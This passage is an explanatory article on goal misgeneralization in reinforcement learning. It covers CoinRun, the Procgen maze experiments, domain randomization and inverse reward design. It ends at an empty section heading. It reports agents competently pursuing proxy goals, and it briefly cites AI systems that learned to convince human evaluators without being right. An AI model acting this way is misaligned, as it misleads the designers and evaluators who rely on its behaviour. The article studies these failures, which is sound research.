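# How the choice of what to randomize in training environments shapes the goals agents learn

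## Training on generated environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Agents need so much practice that they often train in simulated environments that another program generates as they learn. Whoever writes that program decides what varies between environments and what stays the same. This choice affects how well the agent copes with unfamiliar environments. It can also affect what goal the agent pursues there, even when the reward is exactly what the designer intended.

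### A mouse, a maze and a piece of cheese

Procgen is a set of sixteen small video games that OpenAI released in 2019. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) describes its maze game, in which the player is a mouse in a maze that contains one piece of cheese. At every time step, the agent receives an observation, which is a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, and chooses an action, which moves the mouse up, down, left or right. The agent gets a reward of 10 if the mouse reaches the cheese, and there are no other rewards. An episode is one attempt at one maze, and it ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time.

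The rule by which the agent gets from observations to actions is its policy. Here the policy is a neural network that takes in the picture and puts out a probability for each possible move. At the start of training the mouse blunders about more or less at random. Now and then it hits the cheese, and the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the moves leading up to that reward become more probable. The Procgen experiments repeat this for 200 million time steps. What the algorithm tries to maximize is the expected return, the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for slightly less:

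$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. With Procgen's γ of 0.999, cheese after 50 steps is worth about 9.5 points and cheese after 500 steps about 6.1, so shorter routes to the cheese earn a higher discounted reward.

The network's only input is the picture, with no label identifying the cheese as the goal. The reward goes to the training algorithm, which strengthens the moves that came before the reward, regardless of what in the picture the network was responding to.

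### From one environment to many

For a long time researchers mostly tested agents on single environments. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that popular benchmarks such as Atari games score an agent on exactly the environment it trained in. Elsewhere in machine learning this would count as cheating, because researchers usually hold some data back for the test. An agent tested in its training environment can score well by memorizing a route, such as going up four squares and right two to reach the cheese in a maze.

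In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) set out to measure how much this happens. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. They also wrote a generator, a program that produces the game's levels. A level is a single environment, such as one maze or one stage of a game. Each CoinRun level is produced from a seed, a number that fixes all the generator's random choices. Training and test levels can therefore differ but still come from the same generator.

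The researchers trained nine agents for the same number of steps. Eight trained on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth trained on a newly generated level in every episode, about two million in total. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent did best on new levels.

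Procgen extended this approach to sixteen games. In one experiment, the researchers gave agents a fixed sequence of levels, as in an old arcade game, where completing one level leads to the next. In most of the games, the agents became competent over the first several levels. When the researchers then drew the levels at random, the scores collapsed because the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, which was the problem Procgen's designers were worried about. The number of training levels needed to avoid this depends on the game and on how well the agent is expected to generalize. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), the release announcement, says an agent needs 500 to 1,000 levels before it can generalize at all, while closing the gap between familiar and new levels took as many as 10,000 in some games. Past a certain point, larger training sets even raised scores on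 the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mixture of easy and hard levels, which acts as a sort of curriculum.

But a generator varies only what its designer chose to vary. Procgen's maze generator varies the size of the maze, the position of the cheese and the layout of the walls, so these are randomized factors. Its CoinRun generator varies the number and type of platform sections, the crates and the obstacles, but always puts the coin at the far right. The coin's position is therefore a fixed feature, meaning a property that is the same, or has the same relation to reward, in every training level. Test levels from the same generator have the same fixed features, so passing Procgen's standard test, with its thousands of unseen layouts, doesn't show what an agent would do if the coin were somewhere else.

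Kirk and colleagues make a related criticism of benchmarks that vary environments only through a random seed. A new seed changes everything at once, so an experimenter cannot vary one factor while holding the rest fixed. They recommend generators that combine random generation with separate controls for particular factors.

A generator also determines how often each kind of level turns up, which is its level distribution. Writing θ for a level and Λ for the distribution, training on generated levels aims at the average

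$$V(\pi;\Lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[V(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

A level that the generator never produces contributes nothing to this average, however important it may be later on.

### Two uses of "domain randomization"

Roboticists adopted generated environments for a different reason. Practice on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous, so they train in simulators, but simulators misrepresent details such as friction, motor delays and the way light falls on a table. This mismatch is called the reality gap. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, tried making the simulator more varied instead of more accurate. They trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated images, varying the textures, lighting, camera position and clutter from image to image. They hypothesized that, with enough variety,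 the real world would look to the network like another variation. On real images, the network's error averaged about 1.5 centimetres.

That network learned from labelled pictures, without any reward, but other groups soon applied the technique to robot control policies, randomizing masses and friction too. It is still in everyday use. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes it as training on perturbed simulators so that the model tolerates the variation.

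A simulator with randomized settings has the same structure as the maze generator. Each draw of the settings gives a level, and friction is one of the randomized factors. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) write the training objective as an average over the distribution of simulator settings, which is the formula above in different notation. They list the choice of which parameters to randomize among the significant design decisions, and remark that papers rarely discuss the details of randomization even though those details are crucial.

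Researchers who work with mazes and games borrowed the term "domain randomization" and use it more loosely. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses it for drawing environments uniformly at random, regardless of how well the current policy performs. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any training on levels from a fixed distribution. By this second definition, training on a fixed distribution in which nearly every maze has the cheese in the same corner is still domain randomization, though a roboticist would more likely say that the cheese's position has not been randomized.

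Robotics uses the term "domain randomization" more broadly in one respect, since it includes some methods that change the distribution during training, for instance by widening the ranges as the policy improves. Both usages cover training on environments whose settings are drawn at random from a distribution chosen in advance. The difference in usage matters when interpreting results. A finding that domain randomization led agents to the wrong goal may come from a distribution in which one important thing hardly varied, in which case it isn't evidence against randomizing friction.

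### Two ways to go wrong in a new level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail after learning to solve a maze in which neither the starting square nor the goal ever moves. If the policy has memorized its route, it gets stuck when the starting square is moved, which is a failure of capability. If it has learned to find its way from anywhere, it may respond to a moved goal by walking without a wrong turn to the square where the goal used to be. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue in familiar and unfamiliar levels alike. The agent instead pursues a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour in the training levels but different behaviour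 elsewhere.

In a maze this small, the difference can be calculated. Langosco and colleagues compared how probable each path would be under a policy aiming at some square and under a policy aiming at nothing. The probability that a goal-directed policy had produced the path was 0.9999 for the walk to the old square, the same as for a policy that finds the goal wherever it is. For the stuck policy, it was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Their formal definition also requires that the agent's reward be low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that they never formally define "low".

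Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. In their three-dimensional game, the agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It trained alongside an expert bot that always took the correct order, and it learned to follow the bot closely. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent avoided obstacles just as well but followed its new partner and repeatedly incurred penalties, even though its observations included them. Training randomized the order of the spheres but kept the partner reliable, and following the partner became the agent's proxy goal.

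The agent that competently followed the anti-expert scored well below zero, while an agent that does nothing in this game usually scores 0 or 1. The usual remedies for poor generalization may not help with this kind of failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works. A better model should make the agent less clumsy in new situations, but if the agent's estimate of what is rewarding is wrong, it will plan more competently towards the wrong thing.

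Here, "goal" and "pursue" describe behaviour. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a model if it performs the corresponding task well in the setting at hand, whether or not it represents the goal internally or desires it. They are stricter than Langosco and colleagues in also requiring that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting. If it is not, they call the failure one of capability.

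Goal misgeneralization is easy to confuse with reward misspecification, a more familiar problem in which the reward function rewards something other than what the designer wants. As an example of misspecification, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on their answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. Those systems did well by the measure used to train them. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two problems by how the unwanted behaviour scores. It scores highly under a misspecified reward, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. The agent that followed the anti-expert, for example, was penalized by a correctly specified reward function. Both problems can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*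 (2025) points out, when a designer writes an imperfect reward and the agent then generalizes badly from it.

CoinRun is the standard example of agents learning the wrong goal from a correct reward function. It rewards only collecting the coin, and its generator varies most of what a player would notice, yet the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained on it generally ran past a coin that was not in its usual place. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the general question of how to predict an agent's behavior in unfamiliar situations from its training history. People who write generators need to know, more narrowly, how the choice of what to vary determines what an agent pursues even when the reward function is correct.

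## Why a reward function does not settle the goal by itself

Suppose two designers train the maze-running mouse from the same random seed and with the same generator, which always puts the cheese in the top right corner. One designer's reward function gives 10 points for reaching the cheese, and the other's gives 10 points for reaching the top right corner. In every training maze, the two functions give the same reward at the same moment, so the training algorithm makes the same adjustments and produces identical networks. If the designers then move the cheese, the network will fail to do what at least one of them intended. The difference between their reward functions had no effect on training because the functions give different rewards only in mazes that the generator never produced.

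In any environment, not just mazes, training constrains what an agent does only in the levels it trains on, so the goal a designer has specified depends on both the reward function and the level distribution.

### Goals that fit the training levels

A goal can lead to high reward in the training levels without matching the reward function exactly. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues built, the agent gained a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster ran into it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no points. One agent trained in episodes of 25 steps. Monsters were present for almost all of that time, so an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have done well. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Another agent trained with the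 same reward function but in 100-step episodes, which gave it some practice without monsters, and it did not do this.

To define "fit", let a goal be any rule for scoring episodes, so that the reward function R is itself one. Write Π\*_g(θ) for the policies that do as well as possible by goal g in level θ, and Π\*_R(θ) for the policies that earn as much reward as possible there. The goals that fit a level distribution Λ are then

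$$\mathcal{G}(\Lambda)=\left\{\,g \;:\; \Pi^*_g(\theta)\subseteq\Pi^*_R(\theta)\ \text{ for every level } \theta \text{ that } \Lambda \text{ can produce}\right\}$$

A goal g belongs to the set if pursuing g perfectly would also earn full reward in every training level. If the reward function is correct, the set includes the intended goal, but it may also include any number of proxy goals. New kinds of level can remove goals from the set but never add any, because each level is one more condition to meet. The definition doesn't depend on how often a level appears, so even a level that appears once in a million episodes can remove a goal from the set, though it may have little effect on what the agent learns.

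Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a slightly stricter condition. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have exactly the same best policies under every training distribution. Suppose an environment is ambiguous between the reward and a goal that diverges badly from it outside training, and the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training. They prove that the method may then return an agent that pursues the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Real training algorithms are not equally likely to produce every agent that scores perfectly, and *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a write-up of a summer-school discussion, offers the guess that they tend to produce agents with simpler goals.

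### A yellow line in a corner

In a simple example, every training maze contains one object, a yellow line in a corner, and the agent gets its reward for reaching it. A candidate goal can require or ignore each of three features: the object's color, its shape and its position in a corner. This gives eight candidates, ranging from "go to any object" to "go to a yellow line in a corner". All eight lead the agent to the same square, so they all earn full reward.

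Randomizing the line's position in the maze rules out the four goals that require a corner, because an agent that cares only about objects in corners has no reason to move when the corners are empty. Randomizing the line's colour as well rules out the remaining goals that require yellow in the same way. That leaves "go to lines" and "go to any object", and no further change to the line's position or colour will separate them. Separating them requires a decoy, an object that shares some features with the goal but gives no reward. If some decoys are not lines, an agent that goes to any object will sometimes walk to a decoy first and lose time or reward.

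| Training levels | Goals that still earn full reward |
|---|---|
| One yellow line, always in a corner | All eight |
| Position randomized | Yellow lines; yellow things; lines; any object |
| Position and colour randomized | Lines; any object |
| Position and colour randomized, with decoys that are not lines | Lines |

This randomization succeeds if the designer wanted the agent to go to lines. But suppose the designer wanted it to go to yellow things, and used a yellow line because one was available. The reward code might be the same in both cases, say 10 points for touching the target object, and it was correct in the original mazes. After the randomization, the code rewards touching red lines, so "go to yellow things" no longer fits and the randomization has specified the wrong goal. A designer who wanted yellow things should have kept the colour, randomized the position and shape, and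 added decoys of other colours.

Randomizing a feature of the rewarded object shows that the feature isn't necessary for reward, while adding a decoy with that feature shows that it isn't sufficient. Rewarding red lines as well as yellow ones shows that the object needn't be yellow, and giving no reward for a yellow gem shows that being yellow isn't enough. Neither method can replace the other. If the designer had left the yellow line in its corner and only added decoys that are not lines, they could at best have reduced the eight candidates to the four that require a line, including "go to a yellow line in a corner".

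The choice of decoys also matters, because decoys that closely resemble the goal rule out the most alternative goals. In those unrandomized mazes, a red gem in the middle rules out only "go to any object". A yellow gem in another corner rules out four goals, because it satisfies every candidate that doesn't require a line.

The example is simple because somebody listed the features beforehand. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ candidate goals of this kind, so twenty features give more than a million, and randomizing one feature only halves that number. Some goals don't have this form. "Go to lines or gems" still fits the training unless some of the decoys are gems. Langosco and colleagues point out that the CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level might have been heading for a tall, left-facing wall. Its behaviour there fitted both goals, so they had to run further experiments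 to tell which it was pursuing. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. "Book restaurants" and "book whatever the user prefers" fitted its training equally well, and it is unlikely that anyone would have thought to randomize whether there was a pandemic.

### Working back from behaviour to reward

Researchers met this ambiguity earlier in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches an agent behave optimally in a known environment and tries to infer its reward function. Usually many reward functions explain the behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the reasons for this ambiguity into two kinds.

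No amount of observation can remove representational unidentifiability. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount everywhere, never changes which behaviour is best. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything the agent does. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one observed.

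Their illustration is a small grid with walls. The agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding. Or perhaps another square, y, carries a smaller reward, and the agent passes through it whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. In this maze the observer can't tell. Moving the walls settles it: in one new maze the agent's route reveals that y is rewarding, and in another the agent chooses y over x when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. Each experiment, an environment E together with the policy π observed there, leaves a set K(E, π) of reward functions that could explain the behaviour. A series of experiments leaves only what those sets have in common:

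$$K(\mathcal{E})=\bigcap_{(E,\pi)\in\mathcal{E}}K(E,\pi)$$

Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can make any action lead anywhere can recover the reward function to any desired accuracy, except for its units, as long as the reward is not constant. The number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. An observer who can only move walls has more difficulty, but still does much better than one who sees a single maze. In a 10 by 10 grid where the best square was worth 10, their best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) takes up this idea to predict behaviour in new tasks, whereas most earlier work aimed only to imitate behaviour in the old ones.

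Langosco and colleagues connect this to training, where the designer knows the reward function but not the goal the agent will end up with. If the levels that separate two goals appear only after training, the designer is like an observer with too few mazes. On this view, writing a level generator amounts to choosing the experiments. But the positive result in Amin and Singh's theorem does not carry over to training. It assumes that the observer has a complete list of the squares that might carry reward and that the agent behaves perfectly, and a designer has neither a complete list of features nor a perfect agent.

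Shah and colleagues work through a case small enough to solve by hand, in which an assistant learns to book flights by studying a customer's past choices. It scores each flight by adding up its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, with a weight for each: c, s and n. In both of the choices it studies, the customer took the only non-stop flight on offer, which was a night flight. The weights explain those choices if they satisfy

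$$3c\ge s,\qquad n\ge c+s,\qquad c+n\ge s$$

The customer's true weights are c = −1, s = −5 and n = −3, which means the customer dislikes high prices and night flights, and strongly dislikes stops. But c = 1, s = −5 and n = 2 also satisfy the inequalities. With those weights the assistant prefers expensive night flights, and in the test it picks the worst flight on the list. The data don't determine the sign of c because the customer never had to choose between two non-stop flights. One choice between non-stop flights that differed only in price would have settled it.

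### A written reward as evidence

The other theoretical root is *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The designer's reward function works on test maps with dirt, grass and targets. The robot later meets lava, which the designer never thought of, and drives straight in. The paper proposes that the robot should treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, but only on the kind of map it was written for.

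They assume that a designer is likely to write a given reward function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour, by the designer's real standards, in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\middle|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right)$$

Here w̃ stands for the weights the designer wrote down, w\* for the weights the designer has in mind, and M̃ for the training environment. ξ is a path the robot might take in M̃, φ(ξ) counts how much of each kind of terrain the path crosses, and β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The robot inverts the formula to infer w\* from w̃.

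If there is no lava in the training maps, every path has a lava count of zero, so the real weight on lava is multiplied by zero and has no effect. The written reward is then equally probable whether the designer hates lava or doesn't mind it, and the robot learns nothing about lava from it. Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. In one test the robot had two sensors that agreed about the terrain everywhere in training, so only the sum of their weights affected its behaviour. Training left open how to divide the weight between the sensors, just as it leaves open whether the yellow line counts for being yellow or for being a line.

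The robot then chose paths that would be tolerable even under the worst of the plausible reward functions. It mostly avoided the lava and preferred targets on which both sensors agreed. It did less well when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into the known types, because lava could then be mistaken for a target. One drawback acknowledged in the paper is that such a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The robot can also consider only reward functions to which it gave some probability at the start. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on the method, requires little more than a starting probability distribution over the possible true rewards, but someone still has to supply that distribution.

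Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied reward functions that leave something out. In goal misgeneralization, the reward function may be complete and include a heavy penalty for lava. That penalty has no effect on an ordinary agent that trains without lava, because the agent never receives it. Such an agent also does none of the inference described here, since nothing in ordinary training makes it keep track of the several things the designer might have meant.

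### Is it just spurious correlation?

A machine-learning researcher might object that this is familiar, since image classifiers have long relied on backgrounds and other accidental cues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem. In its terms, a training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

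They distinguish this from cases where the training data favour the wrong model. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse in training. In the maze, by contrast, a mouse that goes for the cheese and a mouse that goes for the corner both earn full reward in training, so the reward favours neither. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe their mazes as underspecified.

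D'Amour and colleagues detect underspecification by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed, and checking whether the models then behave differently under unusual conditions. The evidence from games is mixed. Langosco and colleagues found the same failures with several seeds, whereas *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that changing only the seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. If a training algorithm is strongly biased towards one of the goals that fit the training data, it will produce agents with that goal every time, so the consistent failures don't show that the data favoured the wrong goal.

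So the objection is largely right about the cause. Shah and colleagues concede that goal misgeneralization is a subproblem of robustness, whether it is described in terms of underspecification or spurious correlations. For them, it differs from other robustness failures because the agent stays competent, as the one that followed the anti-expert did. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that in ordinary shortcut learning the model finds a shortcut policy, whereas in goal misgeneralization the shortcut is a reward function. A policy such as "turn left at the second junction" stops working when the walls move, but if the agent's goal is "get to the corner", a designer can predict where it will head in any new arrangement of walls and build a level to test that prediction.

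This reply is weaker outside reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues also include among their examples a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, and they describe its goal as detecting snow. But the classifier labels one picture at a time and has no obstacles to get around. We can predict no more about it by saying it has a goal than by saying it relies on snow.

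### Does the agent have a goal?

A different objection is that "goal" is too strong a word for a mere mapping from pictures to moves. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations that combine with knowledge about the world to produce sensible behaviour, which separates them from habits. Psychologists test for this by moving a reward. Once a rat has learned to find water in a maze, the experimenter moves the water. The rat is acting on a goal if it soon stops visiting the old place, and from habit if it keeps going there.

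The mouse that walks to the empty corner looks habitual by this standard, but the comparison is not quite fair, because the rat gets a little training with the water in its new place and the network, in the usual tests, gets none. The mouse also finds its way to the corner through walls it has never encountered, so it is not repeating a habitual route. Since it adapts its route but keeps the same destination, "its goal is the corner" is a reasonable short description of its behavior.

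The essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* takes the objection further, using human evolution as its example. Natural selection favoured primates that left more descendants, and those descendants later invented condoms. The essay argues that they did not wrongly extend a concept of reproductive fitness to new circumstances, because they had never been pursuing fitness. They had other drives that together happened to favour reproduction. A trained agent might likewise have no single goal that could generalize, well or badly. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, by Dorn, Alex and Krueger, provides some experimental support for this. It found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and that their choice between them was often inexplicable.

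Several readers replied in the comments on the essay that "goal" here only describes behaviour, and that the "mis" in "misgeneralization" means that the programmer wanted something else. A co-author of Langosco and colleagues' definition agreed that it has many flaws. For instance, an agent might care about things outside its simulated environment, which a reward function over that environment cannot express. The co-author knew of no definition with smaller flaws.

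The behavioural reading seems good enough for judging generators, but it has limits. Shah and colleagues accept that several goals may be consistent with an agent's behaviour in a given setting, so the agent may have no single true goal. Behaviour also doesn't reveal how an agent represents a goal. Abel and Ho remark that wanting to eat out less and wanting to cook at home more amount to much the same thing. Ascribing a goal is worthwhile when it predicts what the agent will do in levels that weren't used to ascribe it, though it may predict rather little for an agent like those of Dorn and colleagues.

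### Specifying a goal by accident

Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective, which the designers wish for, from the design objective, which they use to build the system, and the revealed objective, which best describes what the system does. Their paper identifies the design objective with the function that scores the agent. The environment generator belongs in the design objective too, because it determines where that function gets applied. Friedl and colleagues explicitly include a procedure for sampling data in their notion of a training strategy, alongside an objective and a learning algorithm.

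Designers make many choices about a level generator for reasons unrelated to goals. In a platform game, for example, the right-hand end of a level is a natural place for a coin. The designers may not have meant to teach agents to run right, but putting the coin there left "run right" as one of the goals that fit the training levels. A reward function and a generator together specify a goal only if no other goal fits those levels.

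Randomization can also rule out the goal the designer wanted, which is worse than leaving it as one of several possibilities. When the yellow line was always in its corner, an agent that pursued yellow things would have earned full reward, so a designer who wanted that goal might have got it by luck. Once the line came in every colour, the same agent would have ignored the red lines and lost reward, and training would have steered it away from the intended goal.

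## What Procgen agents learned when one feature stayed fixed

Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments to show agents learning the wrong goal from a correct reward function. They adapted three Procgen games into four experiments. In each one, they trained an agent on levels from one generator, then tested it on levels where they had changed a feature that had stayed fixed throughout training. The rules and the reward didn't change.

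"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses Procgen because its levels are varied enough to produce competent agents. An agent that has only memorized a route can't pursue any goal in a new level, so the paper lists sufficient variety as a precondition for goal misgeneralization, along with the existence of a proxy goal. Neither precondition guarantees that an agent will learn the proxy. Except where the experiments deliberately varied this setup, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and it got no further training during the test.

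| Experiment | Varied in training | Fixed in training | Changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platforms, crates, obstacles | Coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall | Coin in a random reachable place | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze I | Size and layout of the maze | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
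| Maze II | Layout, position of the target | Target always a yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red line instead | Usually went to the gem |
| Keys and Chests | Layout, positions of keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

### Running past the coin

The original CoinRun game puts the coin at the far right, so the researchers used Procgen's training levels unchanged and altered only the test levels. The trained agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. In a talk on the paper, they compared this with a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

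An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin by accident. The agent that had always trained with the coin at the end missed it slightly less often than it would have by chance. They don't explain the difference, but perhaps the sight of a coin still attracted the agent a little.

Two later experiments suggest that any such attraction was weak. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and ten random seeds. When they made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it had been collecting most of its coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a simple script that switched at random between three ways of moving right. The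 agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and the script in 55.50%. The researchers think it plausible that the agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it jumped up and down against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. However, Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, so skill at avoiding hazards may not explain the difference they found.

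The 59% alone could also fit a mediocre coin collector. Armstrong and colleagues also retrained an agent to go after the coin, using their company's proprietary method and one human choice between two candidate goals. That agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels in this test, only about 13 percentage points more than the agent that ran right. Only the invisible coin and the observations at the end wall showed what the first agent was doing.

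### How far the coin had to move

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed at random in a different share of the training levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran on to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. They counted separately how often each agent died or got stuck, to avoid mistaking a clumsy agent for one with a different goal.

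Two per cent of the 100,000 training levels, or 2,000, had randomly placed coins, but in many of these running right would have collected the coin anyway. Only distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal scores worse on the intended goal, gave the agent a reason to change. If running right collects about half of all randomly placed coins, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues' script, then only about 1% of the training levels were distinguishing levels. The other 99% varied in their platforms, crates and enemies, but this variety did not help the agent learn whether to go for the coin or for the end of the level.

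Shah and colleagues also varied the coin's position by placing it at random within a strip at the right-hand end of every level, and they tried strips of different widths. An agent that trained with coins in the last 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The researchers placed coins at intervals of 10% of the level's length, so this agent can have seen coins at only three horizontal positions during training: 80%, 90% and 100% of the way along. A designer may therefore not need to cover every position that could come up later, at least in this game.

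### A mouse that heads for the corner

In the maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues altered the training levels rather than the test levels. Procgen normally puts the cheese in a random place, but they trained the mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they put the trained mouse into Procgen's original mazes, it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the idea of using a navigation task with a location as the proxy to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in 2019.

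In a second series of experiments, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in that corner, and trained each successive agent with a larger region, up to size 16. The agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was already an imperfect predictor of where the cheese would be.

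One likely reason the maze needed so much more variation than CoinRun is that the mouse lost less reward by following the proxy. The mouse starts at the bottom left. If the cheese is always within a few squares of the top right, the mouse can head for that corner and turn aside once the cheese is near. This often adds only a few steps, though the detour is sometimes longer because two squares that are close together in a maze can be a long walk apart. At Procgen's discount factor of 0.999, ten extra steps reduce the reward by about 1%. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin and stays at the end wall gets no reward. So moving the coin slightly can greatly reduce the reward from following the proxy, while moving the cheese slightly barely reduces it.

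In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of these maze agents, trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 by 5 squares. Procgen's mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25, so that region covers all of the smallest mazes but only 4% of the largest. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside its training region and the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split.

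The mouse's choices were partly predictable. A statistical model that used three distances, including the cheese's distance from the corner and from the fork in the route, predicted them correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that the mouse responded to cheese that looked close in the picture. In some mazes it went to neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. "Head for the top right, but go to the cheese if it is near" therefore describes this agent better than "go to the corner", and an agent with that rule would have earned nearly full reward in training.

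They also looked inside the network to see whether it detected the cheese at all. A layer about halfway through has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers, and 11 of them seemed to track where the cheese was. To check, the researchers replaced the numbers in those channels with numbers from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels also tracked the cheese when it was far from the top right, where the mouse often ignored it. So this agent didn't fail simply because it couldn't recognize cheese in an unfamiliar place. *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same kind of network, found channels that led to the cheese when it was in the training region but often to the top right when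 it was elsewhere.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In Maze II, the generator placed the target, a yellow diagonal line, at random, so no position could serve as a proxy. This is the case in the earlier table where the target is always a yellow line and only its position varies. Four goals still fit the training levels: reaching yellow lines, yellow things, lines, or any object.

The test levels contained a yellow gem and a red line. An agent that pursues yellow things should go to the gem, and one that pursues lines should go to the red line. An agent that pursues any object should take whichever is nearer, and one that pursues only yellow lines has no reason to go to either. Langosco and colleagues report that the agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. Of the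 four goals, pursuing yellow things fits these results best.

As Langosco and colleagues say, this is goal misgeneralization if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. The 102 trials can show that this agent preferred yellow, but not that agents trained this way usually will, because a later rerun over many seeds showed that the preference can switch.

### More keys than chests

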